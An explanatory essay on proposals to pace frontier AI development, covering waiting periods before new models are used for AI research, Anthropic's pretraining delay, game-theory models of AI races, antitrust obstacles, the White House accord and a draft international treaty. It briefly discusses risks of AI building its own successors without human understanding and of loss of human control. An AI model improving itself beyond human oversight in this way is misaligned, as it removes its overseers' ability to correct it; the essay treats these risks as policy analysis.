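The speed limit is the newest part. Amodei described recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI makes the calculations on a company's chips more efficient or writes code to filter data, as it has for years. At the other, models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. He thought AI might soon be capable of this, and that any company would be unwise to try it.

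*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) asks whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. A waiting period before new models can be used for capabilities research partly answers this question, because both uses would be legal with an older model. Someone would still have to decide which uses count as capabilities research and how large an improvement is "significant". If the rule covered only large jumps, a company might upgrade its models in small steps and never have to wait.

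*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and that he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great and he believed that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

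### What Anthropic did on its own

Amodei also announced several steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Parekh reports that he called them experiments, not permanent commitments:

| Step | Terms |
|---|---|
| Waiting period | Anthropic keeps each new frontier-advancing model out of capability research for its first 14 days. Safety and security work is exempt. |
| Delay to the next model | Pretraining starts in January 2027 at the earliest instead of November 2026, a delay of at least six weeks. |
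| Staff | Dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others were now moving. |
| Security | Anthropic put its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. |
| Releases | Anthropic holds back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. |

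Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January so that it could improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights, the internal numbers a thief would need to copy them. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

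Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors did not seem alarmed.

### The most a waiting period can slow things

A short calculation gives an upper limit on what a waiting period can do. Suppose that a developer needs *T* days to turn one generation of models into the next, and that each generation brings the same amount of progress. If the developer must wait *W* days before starting each generation, every generation takes *T* + *W* days. Progress then continues at

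*T* / (*T* + *W*)

of its original speed. With 60 days of work per generation, Anthropic's 14-day wait would leave 60/74, or 81 percent. A 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's proposed range, would leave 60/135, or 44 percent.

| Days of work per generation | Speed left with a 14-day wait | Speed left with a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 93% | 71% |
| 60 | 81% | 44% |
| 30 | 68% | 29% |
| 10 | 42% | 12% |

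A fixed wait has more effect as generations get shorter. If AI eventually did all the work of a generation in almost no time, a 75-day wait would allow fewer than five generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from growing out of control.

### Why the real effect is smaller

These figures overstate the slowdown because they assume that all work on the next generation stops during the wait. In fact, researchers can carry on with the previous model. Let *r* be the speed of research with the older model, as a fraction of the speed with the new one. During the wait, the company completes *rW* days' worth of work, so each generation takes only *T* + (1 − *r*)*W* days. (This holds as long as the company doesn't finish the next model before the wait is over.) With *T* at 60 and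 invented values for *r*:

| Speed of research with the older model | Speed left with a 14-day wait | Speed left with a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all work stops) | 81% | 44% |
| Half that of the new model | 90% | 62% |
| 80% of that of the new model | 96% | 80% |

If the older model is nearly as good, even the wait that Amodei proposed for the law costs only a fifth of the speed.

Two attempts to estimate the delay both used AI Futures Project's model of how AI could speed up its own development. Lifland, who works there, estimated the delay to AI that fully automates AI research and to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the delay to superintelligence:

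| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely on the same model. Lifland also stressed how uncertain the figures are, and they rest on the generous assumption that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Still, Gould and Bostock's explanation is simple. Research continues with the best model the company is already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

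Anthropic's six-week delay achieves even less by this measure. Lifland's median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thought the true figure was a little higher. The delay happens only once, and researchers can keep improving their methods until pretraining starts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". Amodei was comparing it with the lead that one American lab usually has over another, which is rarely more than a few months. The delay could use up much of such a lead for Anthropic but barely change when somebody builds a dangerous model.

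Amodei had written in September that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but his proposals probably would not provide that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that six more generations might separate the takeoff of recursive self-improvement from the point of greatest concern. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The longer waits would be enough, but only if all other work stopped during each wait.

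A regulator who wanted a full year would need a longer wait, a limit on research with older models as well, or both. AI Futures Project's nine-month rule is a waiting period of about 270 days, long enough that the models doing the research would be well behind the frontier. This lowers *r* as well as raising *W*. The public would also usually have access to a model before its developer could use it for AI research, which would give society more warning.

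### What the extra time is for

Extra time reduces danger only if developers and governments use it. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with one. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. Studying their alignment, he wrote, was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By 2026 researchers could learn from the models themselves what goes wrong and how to build AI well, so he expected an extra year of alignment work to be worth much more.

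Some of the benefits of slower development have little to do with alignment. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter, as Reece (2026) quotes it, mentions time to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". Amodei also wanted time for public deliberation about how to use AI.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that at each stage of development, developers need enough time to make sure that the AI they build at the next stage won't destroy humanity. AI can do some of the safety research this requires, which shortens the time developers need but doesn't eliminate it.

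If slowing development gives researchers extra time for safety work, it matters when that time comes. AI Futures Project argued that a slowdown is most valuable late in an intelligence explosion, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AI can help with safety research. A waiting period suits this better than a constant compute cap because it slows development more as the time between model generations shrinks. Anthropic's pretraining delay comes early, but the company assigned staff to use the time.

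### Unused computing power, rivals and wasted time

One objection to any pause is the "hardware overhang". If developers stop training while factories keep making chips, somebody can later use all those chips at once, and AI may improve in a sudden jump instead of gradually. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes how some people who worried about AI concluded that developers should advance as fast as possible, so that the best models would always need most of the world's computing power.

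The size of the jump in compute after a pause depends on how long the pause lasts. If the compute available for a single training run keeps growing fivefold a year, the recent trend, a developer could train a model with 2.2 times as much compute after a six-month pause as before it, and 25 times as much after a two-year pause. A 75-day waiting period would allow an increase of only about 1.4 times. The objection is therefore serious for a long pause that ends all at once, but fairly weak for a waiting period. An agreement could also avoid a sudden jump by raising its compute limit in steps after a pause.

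*If Anyone Builds It* favors a full stop and calls racing ahead to avoid an overhang suicidal, because researchers are too far from solving alignment. On that view, either a sudden jump or a gradual advance would be dangerous only if the stop ended too soon.

Rivals are a harder problem. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead, and the year or two that Amodei hoped for would use up all of it. So his goal seems to require that China also slow down or be held back by something else, such as tighter export controls on chips. AI Futures Project pointed out that an American slowdown would slow China somewhat, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy from and fewer new methods to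 steal.

A pause may also waste the time it gains. *AI pause will likely backfire* includes an argument over whether alignment research needs larger models than those that exist. If it does, a pause on training would delay the research it was meant to allow. Critics called the claim that it does suspect, and the richer behavior of current models has strengthened their objection since 2023. The essay also expects too few countries to join, leaving governments to pause with an inadequate coalition or give up the idea.

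### The case for a full stop

Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In September he described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 when the driver needed to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he wrote that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

The right pace depends on how close the danger is and whether developers can learn to recognize it in time. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, even if AI speeds up safety research. He therefore thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China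 was determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's wider strategy. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and competition for staff and customers spreads them. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, so he doesn't think they make up for speeding up the field.

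Both sides agree that developers should stop if they can't build superintelligence safely, but they disagree about the burden of proof. Amodei would continue until he came to believe that safe development was impossible, while Lifland would stop until researchers knew with high confidence how to do it. Nobody has yet shown that any alignment method will work for superintelligence, so by Lifland's standard developers should stop now.

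### The case against slowing down

Slowing down could also delay medical cures, as Amodei himself pointed out. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die because of a year's delay, so the case for delaying depends on how much it reduces the chance of something worse.

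People who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely have little reason to accept slower development. Lorica considers one fairly unlikely and would rather apply existing laws to particular uses of AI, industry by industry. But Lorica did find it more practical, at least in principle, to require labs to evaluate internal models before using them to develop their successors.

Others think that a slowdown won't happen, whatever its merits. In June 2026 the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called it "literally impossible" in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, saying that even without China, "Elon Musk would never slow down". Three months later, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Musk responded favorably to Amodei's first essay. Musk gave up nothing by doing so, but Anthropic's delay in November shows that a leading developer will at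 least postpone a training run.

Karpf agreed that an unrestrained race was likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the company proposing the rules was winning. Amodei's legal waiting period would partly answer this objection because a government agency could lengthen it, whereas Anthropic alone decides how long its voluntary waiting period lasts.

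## Getting rival companies to agree

Anthropic adopted its 14-day waiting period alone, and its rivals can ignore it. An agreement among all frontier developers would slow the field more, but each company could profit by breaking it, and American competition law may forbid it. In September 2026 the heads of four rival labs publicly supported a slower pace, but the accord their companies signed at the White House later that month has no reported limit on speed.

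### A two-company example

Some invented numbers show how a penalty could change the prisoner's dilemma that developers face. Two companies each choose whether to pace their development or to race, and they value the outcomes like this:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. The same is true for B, so each company gains 1 by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. A promise to pace changes none of these payoffs, so each company still has the same reason to race.

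A penalty changes the payoffs. If a company that breaks its promise has a chance *p* of getting caught and then pays *F*, racing brings an average of 4 − *pF* against a rival that paces and 2 − *pF* against one that races. Pacing is the better choice in both cases once *pF* is greater than 1, the gain from cheating.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 1 |
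| 50% | More than 2 |
| 10% | More than 10 |

False alarms raise the penalty needed to deter cheating. If inspectors also penalize an innocent company with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* > 1. With a 50 percent chance of catching a cheat and a 20 percent chance of a false alarm, the penalty has to exceed 3.3 instead of 2. This matters for a limit on capability because test scores can be wrong by most of a year's allowance.

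Penalties are also limited by how much anyone can collect. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a penalty of this kind, in which customers refuse the products of a developer exposed as unsafe and it earns nothing. If *p* is the chance of exposure, racing in the two-company example would have an expected payoff of 4(1 − *p*) against a rival that paces and 2(1 − *p*) against one that races. Pacing is better than racing when *p* is above 25 percent in the first case and above 50 percent in the second. Between those figures, each company will do what it expects the other to do, so a credible promise to pace would be enough to get both to pace.

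Companies can also punish each other without a regulator. Suppose two companies face the same choice with every new model, and if one races, the other races from then on. Cheating gains a company 1 in the first round and loses it 1 in every later round, so it is worthwhile only if the company expects fewer than one further round on average. This threat should deter companies that expect to compete for decades. It is weaker against a company that thinks its next model could settle the race, because there may be no later rounds in which to punish it. Recursive self-improvement makes that belief more plausible, so retaliation is probably least effective when slowing down matters most.

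### What models of AI races add

The example takes the payoffs as given. Published models are attempts to derive them, and their conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions made about losing and about disaster.

The best-known model is "Racing to the Precipice", by Armstrong and colleagues (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets it out, each company has a given level of capability and can give up some safety to move faster, which pushes its competitors to do the same. With *n* companies, each can expect on average

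*S* × [1/*n* + (1 − *e*)(*n* − 1)/*n*],

where *S* is the chance of avoiding disaster and *e* measures how much worse it is to lose than to win. If *e* is 1, losers get nothing, and each of two companies can expect half of *S*. If *e* is 0, losing is as good as winning, and nobody has a reason to cut safety. Sharing the winner's profits lowers *e*, which is how a windfall clause could slow a race if it were generous enough.

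Other models differ in whom a disaster harms. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that ignores safety saves money and moves faster but risks a setback that harms only itself, and the risk grows the more often it cuts corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a similar private risk. In each round of its game, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each, so without the risk, racing would be better for both and there would be no dilemma. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe earn 59 each on average. Two who are never safe earn 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Safe play is therefore better for the pair only if the chance of disaster is above about 13 percent (1 − 59/68).

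That threshold may explain some of the disagreement over pacing, because people who think a catastrophe is very unlikely see no shared loss that an agreement would prevent. The experiment's main finding was that falling behind drives players to make unsafe choices. This also suggests that companies in second or third place are the most likely to break an agreement, which is another reason to prefer a common ceiling to equal limits on each company's growth.

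*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the risk of a catastrophe that hits everyone can fail to slow rival companies down. Investors normally delay an irreversible decision when a mistake would be costly. But if a disaster would harm a company equally whether it or its rival built the dangerous system, the disaster doesn't affect whether going first is better than going second. Both companies therefore hurry to win the prize.

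This argument assumes that the rival will go ahead anyway and be just as dangerous. In the two-company example, suppose each company that races adds an expected loss of *h* to both. The gain from racing then falls from 1 to 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.4, both companies still race, and each ends up with 1.2 instead of 3. If *h* is more than 1, both pace without any agreement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, in effect, that the real situation is closer to the second case. It holds that racing is not in a competitor's own interest, because the rewards may be smaller than they look and racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

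*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose a speed at every moment, from zero to full speed. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a constant rate, and the danger comes from getting ahead of it. In one version, full-speed racing can persist even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms do, so better safety research alone would not guarantee a safe pace. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes the other results, which are that a low risk sustains perpetual racing, a high risk rules it out, and hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

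*Prizes, Shared Hazard* divides the pressure to race into three parts: companies discount the future, they ignore some of the harm a disaster would do to others, and they want to beat one another to the prize. An agreement between companies mainly addresses the rivalry. A company with no rivals could still go too fast if other people would bear most of the damage.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

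Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But a few kinds are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) pointed out that a coordinated pause has the same form, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

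Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thought a court might be more lenient about AI, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who have no dealings with the companies. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and suits by state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy.

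The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead examined a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers get notice and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme has several versions, and a law could replace all of them:

| Form | Antitrust risk | Likely effect |
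|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Weak, because rivals can carry on |
| Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still holds up another's product | Stronger, if all the leading companies sign |
| Companies promise one another to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se | Strong, if they can check on one another |
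| A statute requires developers to stop at specified thresholds | Little, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy | Strong within one country |

Drafters of a private agreement face an awkward choice, because the verification and consequences that make *pF* large enough to deter cheating are also good evidence in court that competitors made an agreement and of what it said.

Cooperation that doesn't restrict any company's output is easier to defend under antitrust law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, discussed joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources, but warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter companies from even these.

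### The proposed exemption

Felstead preferred a statute requiring developers to stop, but he thought one was unlikely soon. Meanwhile, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance on when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. The two agencies had already opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors.

Members of Congress tried a narrower approach. In June 2026, Bob Latta, a Republican from Ohio, proposed an exemption in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill. On 23 July, Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S.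 Senate, 2026). *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (AIP, 2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for the House companion bill, and no action after the introduction.

The Schiff–Banks bill would let companies share information about serious AI security risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI. The risks it covers include theft by foreign adversaries, help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control, and autonomous self-improvement that could lead to any of these. A delay would have to meet several conditions:

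- The companies first notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, describing the risk and the restriction. They do not need permission.
- Reducing the risk is their exclusive purpose, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving any other.
- If someone sues, the companies have to prove their good faith and their purpose.
- The attorney general can still ask a court to stop the agreement if it is likely to increase the overall risk.

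Companies would still face some legal danger under the bill. Its exemption is a defense they raise after someone has sued them, so they could spend years in court. The "exclusive purpose" test would also be hard to meet for a business that profits when its rivals slow down. But the notices would be secret, so the public could not see what the companies had agreed to. The bill expressly rules out price-fixing and dividing up markets only in the part on sharing information. For agreements to delay, it relies on the purpose test.

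Some support for an exemption had little to do with slowing down. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warned that American companies were failing to cooperate against Chinese labs that copy their models' abilities through distillation.

The idea also had powerful opponents. Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", or an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. Many wanted guidance instead,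 such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a specific plan. One pointed to a long history of industries adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

A business review letter looks like the most practical next step, because the companies could describe one agreement in detail and get an answer without waiting for Congress. But it would not protect them from private lawsuits.

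### The employees' statement of July 2026

The public campaign for pacing began inside the companies. *Pacing the Frontier* was published on 28 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The signatories included Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's Pachocki and Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and senior staff at Google.

The statement asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. It did not ask any company to slow down. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause". Wildeford said they wanted the option of one, with a third party to support it.

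Some signatories wanted more, as they explained in comments published with *Pacing the Frontier*. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, urged labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give people much-needed time but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". In the terms of the example, the signatories wanted someone to raise *p* but proposed nothing about *F*.

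### The chief executives agree in September

On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, a few days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about AI's danger to humanity. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in support.

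The companies agreed on a direction but not on terms. In the most concrete response reported, Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too (ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)). Amodei wanted the government to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. Altman was probably right about admitting evaluators, since a company can do that alone. But a joint limit on speed is the kind of agreement Felstead had warned about.

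The government responded the same weekend, and Saunders (2026) collected the responses in *AIPolitics 29*. David Sacks, who had shaped the administration's hands-off policy, told the companies to go ahead and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, and dismissed the warnings. His economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was studying a kill switch but would like the private sector to run any slowdown. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium and said that companies were responsible for making AI safe. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, also ruled out a moratorium but wanted a much bigger federal role.

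Officials told the companies they could slow down on their own, but the administration opposed the exemption that would make it safer for them to slow down together.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all paying subscribers. According to Huamani, they claimed that the companies had made an illegal agreement, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs did not object to the companies asking for regulation or for an exemption.

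The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement. Four executives publicly praising an essay, without a common limit or date, is weak evidence of one. Still, the suit confirms Felstead's point that companies face litigation long before a court decides whether their cooperation was lawful, and it gives their lawyers a reason to keep future statements vague.

### The White House accord

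On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers of control:

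| Layer | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent unintended hacking |
| 2 | An internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| 3 | An outside auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the others and make sure the company fixes any problems |

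The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. The accord mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", whereas Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

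The reported terms set no ceiling on development speed, no waiting period and no condition for a halt, so a company that follows all four layers may still train its next model as fast as it can. The text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes each company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", which is closer to separate self-regulation than to a joint limit.

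The outside auditors could make misconduct easier to detect, so the accord might raise *p* for unsafe practices. But the auditors report to the company's own board, and the reported terms set no penalty. The accord also doesn't limit speed, so a company that races wouldn't be breaching it. The regular meetings are the most promising part because rivals could use them to work out a common limit, though they would still have to deal with antitrust law to adopt one.

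### Do such calls protect the leading companies?

Critics of pacing often allege regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Karpf argued that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would require rivals to adopt tests and audits that it already carries out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Smaller companies had complained in August, after officials and leading AI companies met at the White House about a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy.

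The accusation fits some measures much better than others:

| Measure | Who bears most of the cost | Does it protect the leaders? |
|---|---|---|
| A common ceiling on capability | The leaders, who reach it first | Hardly, because others can catch up |
| An equal limit on each company's growth | Companies that are behind | Yes, because it preserves the ranking |
| Expensive audits for every developer | Small companies, relative to their income | Yes, unless the law exempts them |
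| Private agreements under an exemption | Customers and companies outside the agreement | Possibly, and secret terms make it hard to tell |

Supporters can reply that a rule may be good even if it helps the company that proposes it. Anthropic also has something to lose. It warned in June that a slowdown could let less cautious developers catch up, which a company trying to protect its lead would not want. Trump asked why the industry's leaders would want regulation that, if strongly implemented, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". His administration's complaint about moat-digging implies that regulation would secure their position. Different rules might have these opposite effects, but a single rule can't have both.

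Amodei's support for mandatory rules is another reason to doubt the simplest version of the charge, since private self-regulation would leave Anthropic freer. Karpf is more persuasive on enforcement. Banks admit government supervisors because the law requires it, and he doubted that voluntary monitors would stay independent with so much money at stake. His point supports public rules, with published terms and exemptions for small developers, more than it undermines pacing.

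Breaking up the leading companies to reduce their entrenchment could make the race worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry's fixed resources among more companies shifts those resources toward speed. More competitors would also make any agreement harder to negotiate and check.

### Compulsion: the proposed ban

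Congress could also force companies to stop. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Newsweek reported that in early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in the Senate and again urged a pause and a ban.

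A ban would largely remove the antitrust risk of private agreements, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. The government could also impose penalties that competitors can't impose on one another. If it caught violators, a company that wanted to slow down would no longer have to trust its rivals to do the same. But the law would not bind developers abroad, and American companies might move some of their work there.

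The hardest part of drafting the bill is defining the precursor traits. Too narrow a definition lets a company build something dangerous that falls just outside it, while one that is too broad covers useful products. Reason objected that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists. Another obstacle is the opposition to any moratorium, which Johnson and Cox expressed in September.

In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. Companies would find this ban harder to oppose because Lehane and Amodei had both warned against attempting fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. The disagreement would then be over how much of today's AI-assisted research the ban covers.

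## Getting rival states to agree

An American ban would not bind developers in China, and the United States would gain little time by stopping alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The paper therefore sets out a draft treaty to halt the most dangerous development everywhere. The AI Futures Project has since proposed a milder deal, in which the United States and China slow down together.

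### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think developers are not on track to solve alignment before somebody builds superintelligence, and they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. Their November 2025 draft treaty has 15 articles. The United States and China would lead the treaty through an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a technical body would do the daily work. Other countries could join the treaty, and some might later join the council.

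The draft limits training by the amount of compute:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Anyone may do it without permission |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may do it, except for purposes the technical body considers safe, such as medicine |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Nobody may do it, with the same exceptions |

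Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as the ceiling allows, and even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used three times as much. Scher and colleagues chose to limit compute because nobody can test a model's capability before training it. They set the ceiling below the level they thought dangerous because better training methods could produce dangerous models with less compute.

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and put it in a facility that other members can monitor. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years for 10²⁴, so smaller clusters are of little use for a forbidden training run unless someone links many together. Monitors would track new chips from the factory, and the council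 could cap how many chips members make each year.

Better methods let developers train more capable models under the same compute ceiling, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across small clusters, and the design of better AI chips. If research continued and efficiency tripled each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model as good as Grok 4 could be trained under the ceiling in about six years. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain, it would take less than three.

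They think governments could keep track of the researchers, because the leading companies employ only about 5,000, of whom probably a few hundred are critical. They also admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". The legal basis for such restrictions would be uncertain in the United States. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech.

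### Outsiders, cheats and countries that leave

Members could buy and use AI chips under supervision, while outsiders would normally get neither chips nor the machines that make them, which gives countries a reason to join. Chip sales between members would normally go ahead, which would reverse American policy toward China. Sales of chipmaking machines would still need the council's consent, since a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

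If a country tries to build superintelligence anyway, members start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, or time is short, any member may take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centers. The member must explain its action publicly and stop once the threat is over, and it may not annex territory or change the regime. Other members promise not to retaliate, but a country outside the agreement has made no such promise and could treat an attack on its data center as an act of war.

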